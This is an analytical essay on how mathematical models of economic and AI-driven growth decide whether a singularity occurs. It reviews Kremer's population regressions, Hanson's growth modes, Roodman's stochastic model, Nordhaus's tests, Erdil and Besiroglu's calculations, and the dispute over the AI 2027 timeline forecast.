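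Whether growth counts as explosive can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that a measure of AI capability, A, grows at a rate of 10 per cent a month, then 20, then 30, and so on. It roughly follows A = e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The logarithm of A is 0.05t², whose percentage growth rate keeps falling. Two modellers who agree on every observation could therefore disagree about whether progress was explosive, if one used A and the other used its logarithm.

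A singularity is harder to remove by changing the measure. If A goes to infinity at a certain date, so does log(A), and so does any other measure that rises without limit as A does. In Moravec's 1999 model, for example, knowledge W follows dW/dt = e^W, and computer speed, V = e^W, therefore follows dV/dt = V². The two equations describe the same process despite their different forms, and both W and V become infinite at time 1.

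The two rival equations in Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky can also be rewritten as power laws. If dA/dt = a·e^(bA), then V = e^A follows dV/dt = aV^(1+b). The exponent is above 1 in the explosive version, where b is positive, and below 1 in the other, where b is negative. A critic who objects to the exponential form but accepts a power law may therefore be objecting only to a choice of units.

The value of an exponent also depends on the scale used to measure technology. If a modeller replaces A by its square, an exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.1. More generally, using B = A^c, with c above zero, changes r to 1 + (r − 1)/c. The exponent stays on the same side of 1 and the date of the singularity stays the same, but the exponent's value can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. This is another reason to be careful when borrowing an exponent from a study that measured technology differently.

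Converting a measure with an upper limit into a different measure can introduce an infinity. Suppose an AI system completes 90 per cent of its tasks correctly, then 99 per cent, then 99.9 per cent. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, this number goes to infinity, while the success rate reaches 100 per cent. Ord compares this with an early mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists later traced that infinity to their choice of coordinates.

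Ord gives the same warning about METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system's capability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems.

Measuring A as efficiency avoids some of this ambiguity. In Ord's equation L = CA, doubling A must mean the same thing as doubling the number of AI workers, which fixes the scale. But the equation then describes only what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion", with more and more workers of the same ability. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he doubts that unlimited efficiency would be enough for every kind of intellectual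 work. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where no such check exists, more computing power might not help, and a singularity in efficiency could leave AI below human level.

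## Can data tell explosive equations from others?

When arguments alone don't settle which equation to use, a modeller can try comparing the candidates with historical data. One or two centuries of data can be too short for this, but growth has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, and a few researchers have used records of that length to look for the equation behind the acceleration.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, all engineers, fitted a power law to 2,000 years of population estimates. Their curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They offered no economic model, and the date became a standard warning against taking a fitted curve literally.

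### Kremer's record of population

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the curve an economic explanation, using the two assumptions described earlier: more people invent more, and better technology feeds more people. In his simplest model, output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, which he sets to 1:

Y = A·p^α.

Income per person is A·p^(α−1). Population adjusts to keep this at subsistence, so if α is 2/3, doubling A allows eight times as many people. Technology grows at the rate gp, where g measures research productivity per person. Together these equations give

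(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)]·p.

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which means a growth exponent of r = 2.

Kremer tested this on 37 growth rates between one million BC and 1990, a period in which population rose from about 125,000 to 5.3 billion. In his main regression, growth is 0.52 percentage points faster for each extra billion people. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero and accounts for 92 per cent of the variation. When he estimated the exponent r from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on how he weighted the observations and whether he included the years after 1960.

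Kremer's figures allow a stricter check. If r is exactly 2, 1/p falls by the same amount every year, and that amount is the coefficient he estimated as 0.52. The last column below shows it for each period.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Average growth per year | Coefficient (percentage points per billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.0 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.058% | 4.5 |
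| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 1.4 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.044% | 0.21 |
| 1000–1600 | 265 | 0.12% | 0.32 |
| 1600–1800 | 545 | 0.25% | 0.36 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% | 0.50 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.03% | 0.47 |

The coefficient is nearly constant after 1800, but over the whole record it varies about twentyfold. This variation hardly affects the fit because the regression measures errors in percentage points. Around 5000 BC, population grew about 13 times as fast as the fitted coefficient implies, but the error is only 0.03 percentage points. Kremer defends this weighting by arguing that ancient growth rates were certainly tiny, whatever their exact values. His defense is reasonable, but the weighting means the good fit comes mostly from the last few centuries.

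A good fit also cannot show that larger populations caused the faster growth. With α = 2/3, population is proportional to A³, so Kremer's model makes dA/dt proportional to A⁴. If technology had instead followed dA/dt = kA⁴ regardless of population, population would have had the same history. The two models differ only once population stops being proportional to A³, as it has in modern times. Under the second model, each doubling of technology multiplies its percentage growth rate by eight. Kremer rejects the second model because growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century and has accelerated much less since.

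Kremer found further evidence in regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania, the smallest of the four inhabited regions, had the simplest technology. The chance of the four regions' technology ranking in this order at random is 1 in 24. This comparison is useful because it tests the proposed cause instead of the shape of a curve, although the regions also differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals available for farming. The sizes of the differences fit the model less well. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed a coefficient of 3.35 points per billion people, more than six times his regression estimate, and even then the model gave the Americas less than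 a sixth of their actual density.

Kremer's fuller model predicts that, for plausible parameter values, the economy eventually settles into steady growth rather than exploding. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so income gradually rises. Above a certain income people have fewer children, and population growth falls. The regression line alone would give population growth of about 4 per cent a year for today's roughly 8 billion people, but the actual rate is about 1 per cent.

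### Growth as a series of jumps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explained the same acceleration without a power law. He assumed that the world economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then changes to a much faster one. He fitted the logarithms of 54 estimates of world product, going back to two million BC, by least squares, so a 10 per cent error counts equally at any date.

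Hanson's first model adds four exponential curves. Each has a starting size and a growth rate, so the model has eight parameters. The slowest curve starts out largest, and the faster ones overtake it in turn. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, the kind of curve that a growth exponent above 1 produces. That hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004.

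The exponentials have five more parameters than a hyperbola, which has at most three, so this is not the comparison between equally simple equations that Hanson had demanded of Yudkowsky. The extra parameters would not normally reduce the error this much, and the usual statistical penalties for complexity would still favour the exponentials. But those penalties assume independent errors, and Hanson's errors come in swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

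Hanson preferred a second model, which combines three exponentials using the constant-elasticity function. It also has eight parameters, because each of its two transitions has one that controls how sudden it is. Its squared error is 8.5 per cent smaller than the first model's. Its three modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, have doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years.

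To forecast a fourth mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble earlier ones. The doubling time had halved about 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. The growth of animal brains before hunting gave him a third figure, 7.3. Halving the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years that many times gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the model. In the four-exponential version, the same method gives a range from about two and a half weeks to four years.

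The date is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. It had not, so Hanson also tried two other methods. Using the number of doublings in brain size gave 2072, and a different way of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Two or three past transitions are too few to establish which method is right.

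Hanson tested his models on data that had not been used to fit them. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth. It grew 37-fold. Later data provide a second test. Hanson's published parameters imply that world product should have grown about 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2019 under the four exponentials and 2.7-fold under his preferred model. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that it only doubled. In both tests, his preferred model gave the worse forecast, although it had fit the data slightly better.

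Roodman's more basic objection is that Hanson's equations, taken literally, imply that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago and only recently grew large enough to notice. The equations describe growth as a function of the date, without explaining how the state of the economy leads to a new mode. Hanson suggests some explanations, such as modes that become possible only above a certain size of economy, but does not build them into the equations he fits.

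Replacing a smooth curve with jumps does not necessarily remove the singularity. If every growth mode lasts for the same number of doublings and each grows 150 times as fast as the one before, all future modes together take less than 1 per cent as long as the present one. An endless series would therefore finish on a definite date. Hanson thought such a series unreasonable and expected physical limits to end it.

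### Adding chance to the equation

Roodman, who wrote his paper at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went back to a single equation but added random events. In simplified form,

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks.

Here y is gross world product, s sets the speed, B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ allows for influences, such as depreciation, that do not depend on size. Without the last two terms, the equation is the power law with r = 1 + B.

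Most earlier work assumes that history follows a fixed curve and the data scatter around it. In Roodman's model, a shock changes the later path of growth. For example, an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years also delays whatever people would have built on it. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for each observation that depends on the previous one, and Roodman chose the parameters that made the whole record most likely. Using data since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so r is about 1.55.

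Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions that the model predicts. If the distributions were right, only about a fifth would. The predicted ranges are probably too wide for these data, perhaps because historians' estimates smooth out real fluctuations.

Projected from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output and a probability of about 10^−69 that no explosion ever happens. That probability assumes the equation holds forever, so it doesn't measure how confident anyone should be in an explosion.

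Roodman's model accounts poorly for the recent slowdown. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820 instead of accelerating. The only variable in Roodman's equation is the size of the economy. Under the model, decades of slow growth are therefore a run of bad luck, and growth should return to the rate implied by the economy's size.

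A rough calculation, ignoring shocks and δ, puts the time left before a singularity at 1/(B × current growth rate). With B = 0.55, a singularity in 2047 would require growth of 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. A doubling between 2000 and 2019 means growth of only about 3.6 per cent a year. Starting from this actual rate would move the date to about 2069, with B unchanged.

Roodman acknowledges the conflict and suggests that steady growth could be a temporary departure from the long-run pattern or the start of a lasting slowdown. He found no theory of steady growth as natural as the theory of acceleration. Charles Jones's explanation relies on steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s.

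*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two periods. For most of history, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when richer people began having fewer children. AI that could replace researchers would restore it. If this is right, extrapolating world product directly is a mistake, but the long record is still some evidence of how output grows when the loop is working.

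### One curve or several accelerations?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that the economy's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He doubted it, partly because the early data are so poor. Kremer's population figures for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Hanson (2000), a later version of the paper on growth modes, explains that the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated early world product from population figures, using a relation between population growth and income observed between about 1850 and 1950. Hanson used DeLong's series, so his fit and Kremer's are partly analyses of the same uncertain numbers.

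Kremer had answered part of this complaint in advance. If historians underestimate population at one date, growth over the next period looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Random errors of this kind hide the pattern he was looking for, in which larger populations grow faster. This weakens the charge that noise produced his result, but it does not address errors that run in one direction for thousands of years.

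Garfinkel also argued that Kremer's main regressions show little more than that growth has increased, because they include the Industrial Revolution, when everybody agrees that growth rose. Kremer's distinctive claim is that growth had been rising with population long before then. Garfinkel found a few separate accelerations more plausible. Radiocarbon studies, which use the number of dated remains to track ancient populations, suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Many economic historians similarly see the Industrial Revolution as a change of phase, with causes such as institutions, culture and sources of energy that a single equation leaves out.

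He also had a more general reason for caution. When something has recently begun to grow much faster, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits the data. But the speedup is usually a one-off change, so the hyperbola tends to forecast badly.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was often testing the wrong value of B. Strict proportionality means B = 1, but the equation has a singularity whenever B is above zero. With growth now at 3 per cent a year, the simple formula puts the singularity 33 years away if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55, and 333 years if B is 0.1. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman is right about the mathematics, though for a small B the singularity is so distant that it hardly matters.

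The table of population growth gives some support to both. Growth was much slower before 5000 BC than after 1600, which favours a B above zero. But between 1000 BC and 1600, when population rose elevenfold, the average rate went from 0.12 per cent a year to 0.04 and back to 0.12. Any conclusion about whether growth rose with population size before industry therefore depends heavily on the very early estimates, which are the least reliable.

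Roodman also complained that Garfinkel never specified how random errors should behave, which makes it hard to say that one model fits better than another. If a model has the wrong shape, its errors tend to come in long runs of the same sign. Kremer had tested for such patterns, so Roodman thought Garfinkel was too dismissive of the regressions. But Roodman's own test gave Garfinkel some support on separate accelerations. When he fitted his model to data ending in 1700, world product in 1820 was surprisingly high, with a probability of only about 0.1. This is weak evidence against a single smooth process, but Roodman agreed that separate accelerations might describe history better.

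Neither of them thought this would make further acceleration unlikely. Garfinkel reasoned that if growth has jumped twice, a simple forecast from past cases should give at least one more jump a better than 50% chance. This forecast includes no date, and a jump to a higher steady rate would not be a finite-time singularity.

### Looking for early signs

One can ask what an economy should look like as it approaches a singularity, instead of fitting a curve to history. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) does this with a model in which information capital (computers and software) improves rapidly and can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution σ is above 1, information capital gradually becomes the only input that matters, producing a Type I explosion, in which output stays finite at every date. For practical purposes, Nordhaus counts growth of 20 per cent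 a year as the singularity.

He first looked at demand. Across 89 kinds of consumer goods and services in the United States, those with the fastest-falling prices tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. This slows overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests of production.

| What Nordhaus examined | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whether σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
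| Whether productivity growth is rising | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Whether capital's share of income is rising | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Whether capital is growing ever faster than output | Capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Whether information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, especially software and other intellectual property | Positive, more than 100 years away |
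| Whether poor measurement hides fast progress in computing | No broad acceleration in the industries that use it | Negative |

The two positive results depend on extrapolation. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth reaches 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share was about 40 per cent at the end of his data. It would take about 85 years to reach 80 per cent if it kept rising at its average rate since 2000, and 200 years at its average rate since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year.

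Extrapolating capital's share in a straight line also gives a result fairly close to the model's, even though growth in the model accelerates. Suppose that σ is 1.25, labour is constant and capital initially grows at 3 per cent a year. If capital's share starts at 40 per cent and at first rises by 0.47 points a year, it reaches 80 per cent after about 70 years under Nordhaus's equations, compared with about 85 years on a straight line.

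Nordhaus's conclusion that the singularity "is not near" is reasonable for the process he modelled, in which information replaces labour in production. He distinguishes this from models in which research speeds up research. His tests are less informative about AI research, because AI could speed up its own development for some time before it affected the capital share or productivity of the whole United States. His data end between 2012 and 2015. He hoped the tests would serve as a running scoreboard, but somebody would have to repeat them with newer data to see whether the results have changed.

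### Equations that agree until the data end

Long-run data can rule out some equations. A constant growth rate cannot describe a population that grew by 0.0045 per cent a year after 10,000 BC and by 1 per cent a year in the twentieth century. Choosing among the equations that allow for acceleration is much harder. Kremer found that a variable rising exponentially with the calendar year could replace population in his regressions, for some choices of its growth rate. That would make growth a double exponential, one of the equations without a singularity in Ord's wider family. The fit alone did not exclude this variable. Kremer rejected it because few economic quantities had grown in that way, which is an argument about causes. Roodman notes that Ronald Lee's 1988 model, on which Kremer built, also produces double exponentials.

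A small change to Roodman's equation shows how little the past may reveal. Let x be the growth rate that the power law gives for an economy of a certain size, with B = 0.55 and a rate of 6.5 per cent at the size of 2019. A rival equation replaces x by

x/(1 + x/c),

where c is a ceiling that growth can never exceed. Setting c at 8.3 per cent makes the rival match actual growth between 2000 and 2019.

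| Size of the economy (2019 = 1) | Growth under the power law | Growth with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.146% | 0.143% |
| 0.01 | 0.52% | 0.49% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 82% | 7.5% |

For periods when the economy was a hundredth of its present size or smaller, the two equations differ by at most about 6 per cent, far less than the errors in the historical estimates. Even a perfect record of those centuries would hardly help a modeller choose between an equation that reaches infinity and one that settles into steady growth of 8.3 per cent. The equation with the ceiling fits the recent figures better, but only because c was chosen to fit them, and a temporary slowdown would have produced the same figures.

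A good fit is evidence for an equation over the range of the data. If the equation has also predicted observations that were not used to fit it, that is a reason to take its near-term forecasts seriously. Well beyond the data, the choice between equations depends on whether the causes of past growth will continue. Kremer's model fits most of history with r = 2 but predicts no explosion, because it includes a mechanism that lowers births as people get richer. Fitting a curve to population before 1900 could not have revealed that mechanism, but a study of how families respond to rising incomes might have.

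## Does the conclusion survive other values and other equations?

If several equations fit history about equally well, a modeller can argue that the choice among them doesn't matter because they all lead to the same conclusion. Modellers call such a conclusion robust. This argument is attractive because it reduces the need to support any single parameter value. But it applies only to the values and equations that somebody has tried, and a loose conclusion such as "growth speeds up" may hold under many changes where a more precise one fails.

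### Three calculations by Erdil and Besiroglu

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that standard growth models "consistently predict explosive growth" once AI can do most or all human work, if the parameter values are realistic. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. They make three calculations and then weigh nine objections.

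The first calculation uses the research loop described earlier, in which output scales with machines and AI workers to the power α, and growth accelerates if α + λ/β is above 1. An appendix also shows how strongly it accelerates. In the long run the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power

(λ/β + α − 1)/(1/β + α).

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, as in the US data, and α = 1, this power is 0.24. Output must then grow about 12,600-fold before the growth rate rises tenfold. An economy that starts on this path at 3 per cent a year takes about 120 years to reach 30 per cent, or about 440 years if α is 0.75. Growth therefore still accelerates with α as low as about 0.68, but reaching 30 per cent this century would need a faster start than the research loop provides.

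The second calculation supplies one, and it leaves research out altogether. Technology stays constant, output is proportional to L^0.7·K^0.3, and the workforce L includes AI workers, which people can buy. If people save a share s of output and an AI worker costs c dollars, the long-run growth rate is

1,262·s/c^0.7.

Erdil and Besiroglu take 10^15 operations a second as the best guess for the human brain and estimate that an AI worker needing as much computation would cost $15,000. With these values, growth reaches 30 per cent if people save a fifth of output, as Western countries have often done. They concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if the brain performs ten times as many operations.

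Their figure for the cost looks too low even without that change. Their example is a $30,000 chip that uses another $30,000 of energy over three years. Running at 40 per cent of its capacity, it performs 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second, enough for 1.6 AI workers, so each worker costs $37,500 for the chip and energy together. The formula also ignores depreciation, although chips that last three years lose about a third of their value each year. The table shows how much people would have to save for 30 per cent growth under various assumptions.

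| Assumption | Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main case in the paper | $15,000 | 20% |
| Main case with 30% depreciation a year | $15,000 | 40% |
| Chip and energy costs from the example | $37,500 | 38% |
| Example costs with 30% depreciation a year | $37,500 | 76% |
| Main case plus a $100,000 robot for each worker | $115,000 | 83% |
| Ten times as much computation per worker | $150,000 | 100% |
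| Example costs after ten years of falling prices, with 30% depreciation | $2,300 | 11% |

Depreciation or the higher cost alone roughly doubles the required saving rate, to a level that some East Asian countries have reached. Together they raise it to 76 per cent. The usual form of sensitivity analysis, which changes one parameter at a time, would not reveal this. The last row assumes that the price of computing, including energy, halves every two and a half years, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for hardware. On that assumption the result becomes much more robust within a decade, but the row still leaves out robots, whose future price Erdil and Besiroglu find difficult to predict.

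The paper also reports that the result survives delays in investment, with only a minor fall in growth. Its equations for delays imply

g² + ηg = ηG,

where G is the growth rate without delays, g the rate with them and 1/η the typical length of a delay. If G is 30 per cent, a delay of one year lowers growth to 24 per cent and a delay of three years lowers it to 19 per cent. Growth is still several times as fast as today, but it misses the threshold that defines the claim.

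In the third calculation people keep some of the work. Suppose that a fraction f of tasks cannot be automated cheaply, that machines supply unlimited amounts of all the others, and that tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. Output then rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)). With f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 the rise is 100-fold. With f = 0.25 and σ = 1/3, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, it is eightfold. An eightfold rise, spread evenly, gives growth of 30 per cent a year only if it takes less than eight years. They admit that they have no good information about f and that the transition could take a long time. They also admit that all the computing hardware in the world could then run perhaps 100 million AI workers, which is far from unlimited. Their range for σ comes from studies of capital and labour, and the value for individual tasks could be quite different.

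Although the models agree, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming that AI that can do nearly all work arrives. Nine objections explain their lower estimate. They give five of these, including regulation and slow automation, a 10 to 33 per cent chance each of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1 to 10 per cent chance each. If the objections were independent, with chances of 20 per cent for each of the first five and 5 per cent for each of the others, the chance that none applied would be 27 per cent. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are related. For example, a low σ would strengthen several at once, and a high σ would weaken them all.

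### Falling returns and a different equation

In its November 2023 reply, FAI disputes the equations more than the parameter values. It calls explosive growth in these models "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics", since in the simplest version growth is steady only if α is exactly 1. It adds that the falling research productivity measured by Bloom and colleagues seems to undercut any forecast that relies on research speeding up further research.

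This is only partly right. The research loop already includes falling research productivity, through its value for λ/β, and growth still accelerates for a wide range of α. The calculation with AI workers does give steady growth only if the exponents add up to exactly 1. But if they add up to 0.95, the growth rate falls by only 29 per cent while the inputs grow a thousandfold, so a forecast of a few decades of fast growth can still hold.

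FAI has a better argument about adding up. A pizzeria that invests its revenue in better ways of making pizza may get increasing returns for a while, but eventually its customers want hamburgers, and ideas about making pizza do little to improve hamburgers. Some newer growth models include this effect by spreading research over a growing number of products, so having more researchers doesn't necessarily make growth accelerate. None of the three calculations uses such a model.

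The reply also favours a different law of technological progress. Citing the economist Thomas Philippon, it suggests that technology grows by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that AI will make the amount larger. Suppose technology starts at 1 and AI raises the annual gain to 0.3. Growth then starts at 30 per cent but falls to 7.5 per cent after ten years, when technology has reached 4. The evidence for this law comes from past technologies such as electricity, which raised the annual gain once. But electricity could not do research, and AI that keeps getting better at research might keep raising the gain. Varying α or λ/β would not reveal this disagreement, because it concerns the equation that contains those parameters.

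### Publishing a threshold

A modeller who can't defend one value of a parameter can instead report the value at which the conclusion changes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* for an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Growth explodes if technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Technological feedback occurs when, for example, better software helps design better chips, and economic feedback occurs because higher output pays for more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses the condition as a requirement that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

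A much simpler calculation shows how the feedbacks add up. Suppose the research returns ratio λ/β is 0.8 for software and 5 for chips, which is roughly what the counts of researchers behind Moore's law implied. Suppose also that AI does all of the software research and 5 per cent of the chip research, meaning that 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.05 per cent to research on chips. In the long run, 1 per cent more AI labour then improves software by 0.8 per cent and chips by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. If AI also does 5 per cent of the labour in ordinary production, output and spending on chips rise by another 0.05 per cent. Together, these effects add a further 1.1 per cent to AI labour, which is more than the initial 1 per cent, so growth accelerates. Software alone would add only 0.8 per cent, which is not enough for growth to accelerate.

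Readers can put their own numbers into such a condition. If AI does the same share, f, of chip research and of production, the sum is 0.8 + 5f + f, which exceeds 1 when f is above 3.3 per cent. A reader who thinks λ/β for software is 0.6 instead of 0.8 will find that f must be above 6.7 per cent. This reader and one who accepts 0.8 disagree about whether 5 per cent is enough, and they know that a better estimate of λ/β would settle it. If they had only a forecast, they would know only that they disagreed about the date. A threshold also separates the parameters that decide whether growth explodes from those that affect only the timing, such as the constant k in dA/dt = kA^r.

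But a threshold is no more reliable than the equations behind it. The addition above assumes that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, σ, is exactly 1. If σ is below 1, people's remaining tasks become a bottleneck and the sum falls. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The answer then depends on the speed of automation, and, as Aghion and colleagues admitted, nobody has a well-founded equation for that.

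Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, in which full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The six-year estimate depends on far more assumptions than the condition for a singularity does, since it requires starting speeds as well as the balance of feedbacks.

### Drawing parameters at random

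In a Monte Carlo simulation, a modeller gives each parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value or a threshold. A computer draws a value from each distribution, solves the model and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a singularity is the model's probability that a singularity will happen. This method shows the combined effect of several uncertain parameters, which changing them one at a time does not.

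The result can depend heavily on the edges of the distributions. Take dA/dt = kA^r with k = 0.1 a year and a starting level of 1, and suppose that r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3. Half of the draws are above 1 and therefore explosive. Moving the range up by 0.1, to between 0.8 and 1.4, makes two thirds of them explosive. It also doubles the chance of a singularity within 50 years, which requires r to be at least 1.2.

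| Range of r | Chance of a singularity | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.8 to 1.4 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 50% | 42% | 33% |

Researchers can estimate r only roughly, so hardly anybody could justify choosing the first range over the second. The third range has the same middle value but is wider, reflecting greater uncertainty about r. It includes more extreme values, which doubles the chance of a singularity within 50 years, although one might expect greater uncertainty to make the forecast more cautious.

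The conclusion also depends on whether the modeller draws parameters separately. The two pairs compared earlier, λ = 1 with β = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.4, fit the same growth rates and both give a singularity. If a program draws λ and β independently from these values, a quarter of the runs will combine λ = 0.5 with β = 0.8, which doesn't fit those growth rates and gives r = 0.7 and no singularity.

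*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) applies the method to AI that improves its own software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. The simulation, which begins when AI can do all AI research, samples three quantities.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times |
| Research returns ratio, λ/β, at that point | 0.4 to 3.6 |
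| Further gains in software efficiency before it reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 times |

As software nears its limits, λ/β falls, so no run goes to infinity, and runs differ instead in how much progress they make before slowing. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that AI makes at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within a single year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of ten years of progress in a year at about 20 per cent. These estimates are more informative than a yes or no about infinity, and the limit on software removes infinite growth, the least realistic feature of the simple equation.

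The shape of the distributions also affects these answers. Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly over the logarithm of each quantity, so λ/β is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Its starting value is above 1 in 58 per cent of draws. If they had spread probability evenly over the ratio itself, with the same end points, that figure would be 81 per cent. Neither choice is based on a measurement, though the logarithm is more natural for a ratio.

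The estimate of the distance to the limits has the weakest support. It comes from interviews about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and reviewers were asked to check the guesses. In an online discussion of the paper, one author accepted the criticism that the uncertainty is far greater than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

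### The dispute over AI 2027

A simulation can vary every number in a model without changing its most important assumption. The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, led to a long argument about this problem. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length such a coder would need.

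The simulation drew the inputs to this extrapolation from probability distributions and assigned a 45 per cent probability to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) that this curve had little justification in either data or theory.

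The mathematics is the same as in Yudkowsky's argument from Moore's law. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. The next table gives the time to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from two very different starting points.

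| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 22 months | 17 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 101 months | 37 months |

The second starting point is nearly a million times shorter than the first, which delays the result by more than six years on the exponential curve but by only 20 months on the faster one. On the faster curve, an AI that could do only what takes a person 15 milliseconds would be about three years from doing tasks that take a person a month. If someone varied the starting horizon and found that the date hardly changed, the result could therefore look robust only because of the curve they chose.

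Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, replied that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor explanations, most of which they would fix, and they paid a $500 bounty. They did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusion about superhuman coders. In discussion, they said that the insensitivity to the starting point was probably wrong, and that with a much shorter horizon they would have put a lower chance on such strong acceleration. They had in effect tied the curve to the present level of AI. That is reasonable, but it means that the equation was never meant to hold in general and that its support came from their judgement about AI today.

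They also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that setting out the calculation lets readers see where a forecast comes from and criticise or improve it. Some readers did so. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a run of the simulation code with the probability of the faster curve set to about zero. Publishing the code made that possible, though only someone who already doubted the curve would think of trying it.

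Another commentary, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, argues that titotal in several places demands too close a match with past data. How close the match should be depends on the reason for expecting acceleration. If AI has recently gained some ability that makes longer tasks easier to learn, a curve for future progress needn't fit the earlier data. But then the earlier data can't support the curve, so the modeller needs evidence about the new ability. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* ends with six different stories that all fit the data.

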